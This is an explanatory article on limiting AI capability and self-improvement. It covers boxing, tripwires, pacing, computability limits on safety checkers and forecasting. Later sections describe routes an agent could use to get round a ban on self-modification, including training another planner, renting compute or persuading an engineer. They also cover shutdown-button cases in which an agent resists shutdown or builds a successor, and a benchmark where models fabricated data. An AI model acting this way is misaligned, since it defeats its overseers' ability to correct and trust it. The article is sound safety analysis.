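# Limiting the capability and self-improvement of AI systems: the safety gained and the usefulness lost

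## What can be limited, and what a limit costs

A capability limit is a deliberate bound on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, as opposed to the goals its developers train it to have. Developers who fear that a system may do harm have broadly two options. They can shape its goals so that it uses its abilities in ways people would accept, or they can limit its abilities so that it can do little to pursue the wrong goals. Limiting abilities requires less knowledge, since developers can keep a system off a network without verifying its goals. But people build AI systems for their abilities, so a limit can also make a system less useful.

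The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two options their usual names, capability control and motivation selection, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* defines the first as restricting what an AI can do and the second as restricting what it wants to do. Bostrom treated the choice as a problem of delegation. A buyer who hires an agent to find a house cannot see how hard the agent looked, and the two have different interests. Developers of a very capable AI would be in the buyer's position, with an agent that might outwit them. Danaher's commentary on Bostrom's chapter, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that developers would have to apply either kind of method before the system became superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at most cognitive tasks, because afterwards they might be unable to constrain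 it.

Bostrom listed four kinds of capability control. Boxing limits the system's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its interests, though Danaher complains that this is hard to tell apart from working on its motives. Tripwires are tests that trigger a shutdown, for instance when a new ability appears or a skill improves suspiciously fast. Stunting weakens the system's own faculties or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware, cutting its memory or narrowing the data it can process.

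A heavily stunted system is just another piece of unintelligent software, but a lightly stunted one may overcome its limits. Withholding information has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. Even if a developer gives a system only facts about peptide chemistry, those facts may bear on other fields in ways no human has noticed, and a strong enough reasoner could work out a good deal about the world from them.

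*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, raises a more general objection. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a dangerous system. They don't give anyone a safe way to use its full capabilities, and somebody less careful may build an unconstrained system that overtakes it. On this view, capability control is like slowing down AI research, and is useful because it gives people more time. The guide acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one with good goals, or might help people reach a more stable situation.

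### Five things a limit can act on

"Weaker" can mean several things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats capability, autonomy and access to the outside world as separate conditions of danger. It points out that a fairly limited system can still be hard to control once an organisation deploys it widely or connects it to consequential decisions. Anyone setting a useful limit therefore has to specify what it restricts, and there are five main candidates.

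The most obvious thing to limit is the level of ability, meaning how hard a problem the system can solve. A lorry's speed limiter sets this kind of limit, keeping the vehicle under a set speed however hard the driver presses the pedal. The nearest equivalent for AI is a ceiling on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods improve, so a fixed ceiling allows stronger models each year.

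Breadth is the range of problems a system can handle. A railway ticket machine may sell tickets faster than any clerk, but it can do nothing else. The peptide-chemistry system would also be narrow, if the restriction held. A narrow system can still have a high level of ability, so a rule that covers only general systems could miss a dangerous one. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, warns that dangerous self-improvement could start in a system that lacks strong general intelligence but is unusually good at writing code.

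Autonomy is the freedom to act without a person's approval. In many offices a junior clerk prepares a payment and a manager has to sign it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the AI version, an "Oracle AI" that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and concluded that even so narrow a design presents considerable challenges. One of them is familiar from the office. The person who carries out the answers is now the channel to the outside, and a clever system could manipulate that person. (Level, breadth and autonomy also appear, under the names intelligence, generality and autonomy, in a framework for building narrow tools.)

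A limit can also restrict changes to the system itself, much as the seal on a taximeter stops the driver from altering the tariff without stopping the meter from calculating fares. In an AI system, the limit would protect the program code and the weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine a model's behaviour. Turchin names three things a system needs before it can begin to improve itself: a model of itself, access to its own source code, and the conclusion that its goals call for improvement. If he is right that all three are necessary, blocking any one would prevent self-improvement, but only access to code resembles an ordinary permission setting.

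The last thing that can be limited is the speed of improvement. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Several European countries take a similar approach with motorcyclists, who must spend two years on a mid-sized machine before moving up to the most powerful ones but face no limit on what they may eventually ride. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced a form of pacing in November 2026: a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

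The reasoning behind pacing fits in one line of notation that Sienicki and Sienicki use for what they call the capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the range of consequential things AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. Pacing slows the growth of C_AI while people work on raising C_control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how long to wait. Knowing whether the gap is widening is also not enough to judge safety, because a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin and a constant one may already be unsafe.

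### Recursive self-improvement

Limits on self-change and on speed matter mostly because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. The mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under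 control. Later quotations often drop this condition, though Gizmodo prints it in full.

Two quite different arrangements now go by the name of RSI. In one, a single program rewrites its own code and then runs the new version. Turchin sorts what such a program could improve into hardware, learning, code and goals, and expects diminishing returns at each level, though gains on different levels could multiply. Testing would slow the process as well. To confirm that a new version of a chess program is 1 per cent better than the old one, he reports, a programmer has to run more than 10,000 games between them. (A score of 5,050 to 4,950, his illustration, lies only about one standard deviation from an even result if no games are drawn, so a careful programmer would want several times as many.)

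In the other arrangement, a laboratory uses its current model to help build the next one. The model writes code, runs experiments and produces training data, and researchers decide what to do with the results. The organisation improves, but no program edits itself. Turchin also treats this case separately. The difference matters when designing a limit, because preventing a program from changing its own code would stop the first arrangement but not the second. "Full" recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the extreme case in which the loop runs without human involvement.

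An AI could contribute more than better software to its successors. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what the AI improves.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Forethought's rough chance that the loop alone sustains accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, training data and post-training methods | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% |
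| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, with robots | Years to build new factories | 80% |

Forethought expects companies to automate the loops in that order, since software work is entirely virtual and AI laboratories have direct access to their own workflows. The probabilities depend on how much extra output the loop yields when its input doubles. If output more than doubles, each round of progress takes less time than the last. If it less than doubles, progress slows again after an initial jump. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of software output for every doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model where compute stays fixed, past effort accumulates and research labour grows in step with software efficiency, a value of 1.2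 makes each doubling of efficiency take about 11 per cent less time than the last, while a value of 0.4 makes each take nearly three times as long. These figures leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation, and a deliberate limit would be one of those bottlenecks.

All this was speculation when Good wrote, but some of it can now be measured in frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research and development, and report that those abilities are growing fast and getting harder to measure. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), their organisation, the nonprofit METR, also found that Anthropic was developing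 its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) has not arrived, since AI still cannot build its successors without people. But a laboratory that keeps its newest model out of its own research now gives up a tool it would otherwise use every day.

### The usefulness cost

The usefulness lost to a limit is the performance, revenue, speed or adaptability that someone gives up because of it. Whether a limit is worth this loss depends partly on who else is in the market, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

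In a hypothetical example, a developer with no competitors has a system worth 100 units a year. Each year the system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost 1,000 units, an expected loss of 20. A limit would remove all of that risk and a tenth of the system's value. An equally good rival then enters the market, accepts no limit and carries its own separate 2 per cent risk. A disaster would hurt everyone, whichever developer caused it. If the first developer also rejects the limit, the two split the market evenly and the combined risk is about 4 per cent. If it accepts the limit, its product is a tenth worse and, in this example, only 30 per cent of customers stay.

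| First developer's situation | Value of its product | Expected loss from disaster | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no limit | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Alone, with the limit | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Unrestrained rival, no limit | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Unrestrained rival, with the limit | 27 | 20 | 7 |

The limit removes 20 units of expected loss in both cases, but only the sole developer should accept it, because losing customers to a rival raises the cost of the limit from 10 units to 23. This conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. Even against the rival, the limit would be worth its cost if a little over a third of customers stayed, or if the disaster were bad enough. To justify the limit, the disaster would have to exceed 500 units for the sole developer and 1,150 for the competing one. If both developers accepted the limit, each would net 45 units, compared with 10 when neither does, though either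 could then reach 50 by quietly dropping it.

The example understates the possible loss because it assumes that the limit always removes a tenth of the product's value. The loss from limiting adaptability is harder to estimate. If unrestricted products improve by 20 per cent a year and a limit keeps one product unchanged, that product falls from 90 per cent of their value to 75 per cent after a year and about 62 per cent after two. The pressure to abandon the limit grows with the gap, and it can come from inside the project. Bostrom expected developers to lose patience with tripwires that kept halting their work. Loosening the limit over time reduces the loss but brings back some of the risk.

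The example also relies on figures that nobody has, since both the 2 per cent and the size of the disaster were assumptions. Engineers can estimate such numbers for a lorry because they know how fast it can go. With an unbounded system, nobody can state in advance a level its capabilities will not exceed, so nobody can soundly estimate the loss.

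## Why a system without limits is hard to predict

Nobody can state a ceiling for an AI system's abilities. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives one reason, which is that AI systems learn how to reach a goal without being told how, so their developers cannot reliably work out what the systems will do to reach it. Complexity alone does not explain the problem, because engineers can predict many machines without following their workings in detail. Nobody knows where each molecule of steam in a boiler will go, but the safety valve still opens at the right pressure. The policy plan *A Narrow Path* turns the worry about unpredictable AI into a rule, "no unbounded AIs". Arguments for such statements come from both logic and experience, but most prove less than they first appear to.

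### Predicting a smarter player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes Vinge's conclusion that writers face this difficulty whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

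Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI safety applied the idea to machines. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play those moves and be as good at chess as the machine. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a player better than themselves.

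Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they could predict that it would usually win. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with an imaginary second machine, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities that a decent club player would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The player's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines, yet the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move from Deep Blue is probably good, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Knowing a machine's goal thus helps an observer predict the outcome of the game in a way that a list of likely moves does not.

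*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) recasts the principle as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be equally intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof establishes only that nobody can predict every decision exactly. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. The proof also doesn't rule out correctly predicting one important decision, such as whether the system will copy itself to another computer. The principle also concerns unaided prediction. In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader points out that a patient human could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and obtain every move, though it would take impossibly long.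 A developer with a copy of a model can get its decisions quickly by running it, but learns only how it behaves in the situations tested.

Critics of the principle go further and say that the moves hardly matter. Yampolskiy quotes two of them. Bostrom expected several things about a world of superintelligences to be predictable, including that competing agents would follow economic logic and that their builders' values would shape the outcome. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought the laws of physics would at least exclude some possibilities. Similarly, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some physical processes with no shortcut for predicting their details become predictable when the small-scale detail is left out.

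This is a good objection for chess, because everyone knows the goal and the rules allow only certain moves. Outside board games, there are endless ways to reach any given result, and Yampolskiy observes that most of them have harmful side effects. We could therefore be confident that a system will succeed without knowing whether it will harm people in the process. The objection also depends on observers knowing the system's goal, which developers of a trained model can't take for granted.

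The principle makes self-improvement awkward, because whoever approves a smarter successor, whether a person or an AI, must do so without knowing what it will do. They have to reason about its design in general terms, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they examined how the program searched for moves and concluded that it would play to win.

### What no general checker can decide

Approving a design would be much easier if someone could prove from the program's code that it never does harm. Computability theory, the study of what computers can and can't work out, shows that no method can do this for every program.

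The halting problem is to tell, given any program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure gets this right in every case. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. The contrary program then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would halt exactly if it did not halt, so the supposed procedure cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to any non-trivial behaviour, meaning one that some programs show and others don't. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will show a given behaviour of this kind.

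Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which a journal published in 2021. They assumed that a safety engineer already had a perfect set of control strategies, written in precise code. The engineer would still need a checker that takes any program and its data and reports whether running it would harm people. No such checker can exist. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T in a sealed simulation, where T can do no harm, and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program does harm exactly if T halts, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

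The impossibility result applies to a checker that must handle every program anyone might submit. A program that prints the date and stops is clearly harmless, and programmers can guarantee that a program halts by allowing only loops with a fixed number of repetitions. The result leaves open whether developers could restrict themselves to designs they can check.

Restricting the designs sacrifices some usefulness. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites Gumbau Mezquita's result that no verifier can be sound, complete and decidable at once for systems that can modify themselves and run any computation. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe change, a complete one approves every safe change, and a decidable one always reaches an answer. A cautious developer would presumably give up completeness and accept a verifier that rejects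 some safe changes, losing the usefulness those improvements would have added.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example of how knowing a program's design helps a tester predict its behaviour. The program takes a whole number, adds up certain of its last three binary digits and reports whether the total is odd or even. The tester knows this much, but not that the program adds only the ones and twos digits. The tester tries 3, 5 and 6 and gets even, odd and odd. A program that used only the fours digit would give the same three answers but a different answer for 1. If the tester had tried 1, 2 and 4 instead, each test would have isolated one digit, and the three answers would have been enough to predict the program's output for every whole number.

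The guarantee depends on knowing in advance what form the program takes, which no number of test results could establish. Lu also proves that no general procedure can determine this form from arbitrary code, even when it only has to tell two candidate programs apart.

Frontier models fall between these cases. A single pass through a neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it halts, and every real computer has finite memory, which makes its behaviour decidable in principle, though the check might take billions of years. But developers did not choose these designs to be checkable. Aguirre describes the weights as mostly inscrutable numbers, and a model that can write and run its own programs is no longer confined to a form anyone specified. The halting argument does not show that such a model is dangerous, but it does mean that developers who want a guarantee about its behaviour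 have to design for one from the start, because they can't count on getting it by inspecting the model later.

### Small errors in a growth rate

Even a developer who could verify today's system would need to know how fast it will change. Suppose a single number, I, measures capability, and that more capable systems improve faster according to the equation

dI/dt = I^p

The exponent p sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Starting from I = 1, the solution is I(t) = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)), except when p = 1, where it is e^t, ordinary exponential growth. Three nearly equal values of p give the following results.

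| Time | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | about 8,100 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

At time 1 the highest figure is about a tenth above the lowest, and measurement noise could easily hide the difference. By time 9 one system is 16 million times as capable as another. With p = 1.1 the quantity in brackets is 1 − 0.1t, which reaches zero at t = 10, so capability becomes infinite at that time.

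Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the general rule. If capability I grows at a rate of at least aI^p, for some constant a and p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than time I(0)^(1 − p)/(a(p − 1)), which is 10 for the example in the table. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, capability may still grow enormously but never becomes infinite in finite time. They propose that companies estimate p from their own records by plotting the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of capability and measuring the slope. This would require precise measurement, because when capability doubles, the growth rate should rise by a factor of 1.87 if p is 0.9, 2 if it is 1 and 2.14 if it is 1.1. An error of about 7 per cent in that factor is enough to put the estimate of p on the wrong side of 1.

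Capability can't become infinite, because data centres run out of electricity, cooling and memory bandwidth. Jafari and colleagues use such limits to show when a runaway is impossible. But a physical ceiling helps prediction less than it seems to. With a ceiling of 10,000 in the example, the fastest system reaches it at time 6, the middle one at 9.2 and the slowest at 15.1. We then know how far capability can go but are still uncertain when it will get there, and the ceiling may be well above the level at which the system is dangerous.

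A more damaging criticism is that no agreed scale for I exists, so p partly reflects a choice of units. Growth that is exponential on one scale (p = 1) is linear on the logarithm of that scale (p = 0). Jafari and colleagues base their scale on prediction errors across a set of benchmarks, and list the choice of metric as a limitation of their framework. The example is best read as a warning about extrapolation, not as a forecast.

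Still, the available estimates do not settle which side of the line AI research is on. In the simple model behind Forethought's figures for software research, r doublings of output per doubling of effort correspond to p = 2 − 1/r, so its central estimate of p is about 1.17 and its range is roughly −0.5 to 1.7. Economists have also reached conflicting results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a study by Whitfill and Wu of whether research labour could substitute for scarce computing power at four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model it could, which would permit acceleration through software alone, but in a version that accounted for the size of the largest training runs, it could not.

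### What a system can learn from itself

Showing that a system cannot teach itself beyond a certain point might establish a firmer limit. Chen and colleagues report results of this kind. According to their summary, a language model that trains on its own output cannot improve without bound unless it has a continuing supply of outside information or some ingredient that current systems lack. How firm this limit is depends on the assumptions behind the results.

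Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, set out the central calculation. Treat a model as a probability distribution Q over possible texts, and train a successor R to predict texts that the model generates. The successor's expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output, which the successor can't change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far the two distributions differ. The second term is never negative and reaches zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, and training has preserved the model without improving it.

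In practice the copy is worse, because each generation learns from a finite sample and rare outputs tend to drop out. In a simplified version where each new model reproduces the frequencies in its sample, training on N outputs removes on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 1,000 outputs per generation, expected diversity halves in about 690 generations. Researchers call this degeneration "model collapse" when it is severe.

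Outside data can counteract degeneration, and surprisingly little may be enough. Suppose each generation mixes in a share of data from a fixed external source. If the shares run one half, one third, one quarter and so on, they shrink towards zero, yet the model still converges on the source. If they run one quarter, one ninth, one sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains forever. The model converges only if the sum of the shares grows without limit. Chen and colleagues, citing an earlier version of Zenil's paper, report that degeneration follows when the outside share shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now call that formulation too strong.

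The calculation also assumes that the successor's only target is its predecessor's output. If the target is instead an independent test of success, the result no longer applies. A chess program can generate all its own games and improve for a long time, because the rules determine who won. A theorem prover can invent its own conjectures as long as a proof checker rejects the bad proofs. In DeVilling's *Mirror Loop* study, one of the experiments in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent. Adding a single verification step in the third round made that amount rise again.

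The data-processing inequality from information theory gives a related bound. It implies that no amount of thinking can make a system's output reveal more about an unknown part of the world than its data and background knowledge already contained. But a system may have much to learn from data it already has. For example, a large number fully determines its factors, but finding them can be hard. Lu likewise states that his theorems establish no limit on the rate of future self-improvement, and *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* warns against reading its own bounds as proof that capability cannot grow.

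The models at AI laboratories execute code, take tests and use data from the world, so they do not learn only from their own output. Chen and colleagues describe a system called A-Evolve-Training that ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement, though people had set the objective and the range of options. It came eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external results did not improve. The system detected the gap and changed its search so that it no longer relied on the misleading score.

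The part of this theory that is useful for prediction concerns the test that decides what counts as better. As long as that test is external and fixed, as in chess, people know at least what the system is improving at. Zenil and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion would need more than a fixed test, since a system expanding into new fields would have to improve its tests as well. Once it rewrites them, an observer can't use the mathematics of self-imitation or the fixed rules of a game to predict where it is heading. According to the survey, nobody has established how little outside information is enough to keep a loop improving.

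### The forecasting record

Besides the mathematical arguments, there is evidence from years of attempts to forecast AI capabilities. An early dispute was over what Jason Wei and colleagues called emergent abilities in 2022. They defined these as skills that small language models lacked and larger ones had, and that could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then climbed steeply.

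Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. If a task has 20 steps that succeed independently, and all of them must be right, a model that gets 80 per cent of steps right completes about 1 per cent of tasks. At 90 per cent per step it completes 12 per cent, at 95 per cent it completes 36 per cent and at 99 per cent it completes 82 per cent. The score seems to jump even though the underlying skill improves gradually. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit instead, many of the apparent jumps became smooth curves.

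They were right about the measurements, and their explanation makes some abilities easier to forecast. But for a dangerous task, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A twenty-step cyberattack may shut down a hospital if it completes every step, but it is only a nuisance if it fails at the nineteenth. To forecast a successful attack from failed ones, someone has to know which steps the attack requires, measure how well weaker models perform each step, and be right that no easier route exists.

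Forecasts of specific milestones have often been too cautious. In a tournament that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked expert forecasters and AI specialists whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The average estimate in both groups was below 10 per cent, but in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-level scores. Aguirre had noted a few months earlier that AI systems were passing benchmarks years ahead of predictions. Measurement also became a problem in 2026, as METR found that research-related abilities are getting harder to measure.

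It is too early to judge some forecasts. In March 2025 Aguirre reported that forecasters with good records gave a 25 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence, by some definition, within one to two years and a 50 per cent chance within two to five. The first period ends in March 2027, when people will probably still be arguing about the definition.

A good score can also overstate what a system can do. In ResearchArena, a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, coding agents carried out machine-learning research from start to finish. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading conference. Reviews that also examined the code and results showed that these ratings were too high.

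Trends in average scores have plausibly held up much better than guesses about milestones, since an average over hundreds of tasks smooths out sudden gains on any one of them. The same smoothing makes the average a poor guide to a particular dangerous ability. Lu's experiments show, in a simple setting, that a program can be right almost always and still be unpredictable on a rare input that matters. When only 1 per cent of the inputs came from the full range and the rest from a familiar part of it, a statistical test approved the learned program in about 91 per cent of trials. The approved programs had an average error of about 0.3 per cent. A stricter test, which required certainty about every input, approved fewer than 5 per cent.

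*SciIntegrity-Bench*, a 2026 test that Chen and colleagues discuss, put seven leading models in situations where the only honest course was to admit failure. The models acted dishonestly 34.2 per cent of the time overall. But all seven made up data when the data for an analysis was missing, which nobody could have predicted from the average, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it.

Testing directly for an ability that developers fear is better than inferring it from a general score, but the result depends on the tools and computing budget the model is given. In studies of automated discovery that the survey cites, success depended heavily on how the surrounding software divided the computing budget and handled failures, whatever the model's own ability. A test that finds a model can't do something therefore shows this only for the tools, budget and ingenuity that the testers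 applied.

### What a limit would have to fix in advance

A limit makes prediction easier when it rules out possibilities that the forecaster would otherwise have to imagine. A declared goal rules out few of them. The rules of chess made Deep Blue easier to predict by restricting the means available to it, and the equivalent for a general AI system would be a fixed list of tools, permissions and resources. Testers could then examine the system with the same equipment it will have in use. If customers later connect it to better software or give it ten times as much computing power, the earlier test results no longer apply.

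Lu's tester could settle every case with three questions only because the program had a known form, so a developer who wants that kind of assurance has to decide beforehand which parts of a system may change. Any other change would need a new argument for safety. A system that helps to improve itself would also have to be prevented from changing the test that decides whether a change is an improvement. Otherwise it could drift in any direction while its scores kept rising.

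A safety margin has to allow for growth, and fixed time intervals are a poor way to set it. Between times 5 and 9 in the growth example, the slowest system becomes about 11 times as capable and the fastest about 10 million times. A rule requiring a safety review every four units of time could therefore allow anything in that range between reviews, depending on a number that nobody can measure well. Requiring a review after each doubling of measured capability would make the growth between reviews more consistent, provided that the measurement kept working and the review could interrupt the process.

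Each of these restrictions makes a system less adaptable. A system with a fixed set of tools can't use a better tool that appears later, and one that must satisfy a fixed test may keep satisfying it after the test no longer matters. Chen and colleagues call this second problem frame lock-in, in which a loop can be stable, honest and well grounded but still pursue an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. Someone outside the loop has to notice and change the objective, and the system's behaviour under the new objective is again untested.

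## An agent designed not to improve itself

The most direct way to keep a system in the form its developers tested is to build it so that it never rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes this design. Such an AI runs on algorithms that people understand, does not extensively modify itself, and gets its advantage from something simpler, such as a very large cluster of computers. The article imagines one that works out how proteins fold and designs nanotechnology on Google's or Amazon's machines while people continuously watch its processes and the problems it is trying to solve. This design would make several hard problems much simpler, including how to keep an agent's goals stable while it rewrites itself.

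It is unclear what counts as self-improvement. A neural network, for example, changes itself in a sense during training. In the discussion below the article, a defender of the idea says this doesn't count as long as people still understand the algorithm and can monitor the AI's thoughts. A frontier model only partly meets that standard, because engineers know the training algorithm but can't interpret most of what the weights encode. Another commenter asks about an agent that keeps replacing its own features, the patterns it uses to interpret data, with better ones, but nobody answers.

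Developers who choose this design give up the gains from self-improvement, and nobody knows how large those gains are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, gave this as one reason for not confining its research to such agents. A critic in the same discussion sees the proposal as one more plan to build inefficient AI and then coordinate against anyone who builds the efficient kind. He thinks such plans are doomed unless the world becomes convinced that the danger is extreme. The defender has in mind the narrower case of a rich organisation with a technical lead, which might give up the gains and still keep pace with a smaller rival whose AI improves itself, for as long as the lead lasts.

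### Why a ban invites a way round it

In this literature, an agent "wants" something if it reliably chooses actions that bring it about, whether or not it has feelings. Suppose a hypothetical machine makes 1,000 paper clips a day and has 100 days to make as many as possible. If it spends the first ten days rewriting its planning software and becomes 20 per cent more productive, it makes 108,000 clips instead of 100,000. Its best plan therefore begins with self-improvement, even though its goal is only to make paper clips.

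The calculation gives the same result if the machine cures patients or proves theorems. Writers on AI safety therefore call self-improvement a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning a step that helps with many different goals, though not all of them. If the machine had fewer than 60 days, it would make fewer clips by spending ten of them on the rewriting. The incentive is strongest for open-ended goals and for agents that compare long-term plans.

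Suppose the designers now forbid the machine to edit its own code. Greater capability is still worth 8,000 clips to it, and the ban rules out only one way of gaining it. The machine could train a separate program to do its planning, rent more computers or persuade an engineer to make the edit. Arbital compares this with the invention of the calculator. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently, so they invented a device to do it for them. An agent that would prefer to think very differently from the way it does might do something similar, and its supervisors would have to catch every attempt.

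Banning each route in turn tends to fail, as Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* illustrates with a shutdown button. Designers first give an agent a reason to want the button to exist, but the agent prefers that nobody press it. They then make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it, which gives it a reason to stop people from wanting to. When they make it want to shut down after a press, it builds a second agent to finish its task. The problem keeps returning because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running.

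Yudkowsky draws from this the principle that developers should never run a search that they hope will fail. A system looking for a way round a safeguard may consider options that its designers never imagined, so they could not be confident of having ruled them all out. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* applies this principle to plans for limiting an AI's capabilities. Every such plan needs a way to remove the incentive to self-improve, because otherwise the only defence is a measure that the AI has an incentive to defeat.

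Designers can remove an agent's drive to improve itself in two ways, which Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* calls directing and limiting. A directed agent would want to leave its own design alone. A limited agent would never consider plans about its design, because its programmers had not allowed it to think about that subject. Locking the agent's code is opposition, which Yudkowsky accepts only as a fallback, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor.

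Nobody knows how to do either reliably. An accurate model of the world includes the computer on which the agent runs, so an agent that is good at explaining its surroundings will tend to discover the subject it was meant to avoid. Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* points out that an agent indifferent to a piece of safety code would tend to leave it out of the next version of itself, so the agent needs a positive reason to copy it. A deadline would weaken the incentive in the paper-clip example without solving either problem. Quantilizers weaken the search itself by limiting how hard a system optimises.

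### Holding a system near human ability

A developer could instead try to make the system too weak to get round its restrictions. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes keeping an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of human intelligence, at or below the level of an average person. The term "artificial stupidity" comes from programs that make deliberate mistakes. Video-game designers, for example, make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot because perfect aim would spoil the game.

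They first recommend limiting the system's hardware. Published estimates put the brain's speed at no more than 10^17 operations a second and its storage at no more than 10^15 bits, but they advise giving the system far less storage than that. They consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe because compressed English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes, and a system that stored it would have direct access to an enormous amount of human knowledge. They would also limit the system's working memory to two or three items and make it take longer to reach complicated decisions, as people do.

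The storage ceiling shows how much usefulness this would sacrifice. A model with 30 billion weights, well short of the frontier, takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and 15 gigabytes even when engineers compress each weight to half a byte. A limit on operations could instead be too loose, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge. Evolution did not necessarily give the brain efficient algorithms, so a better-designed system could do more than a person with the same number of operations.

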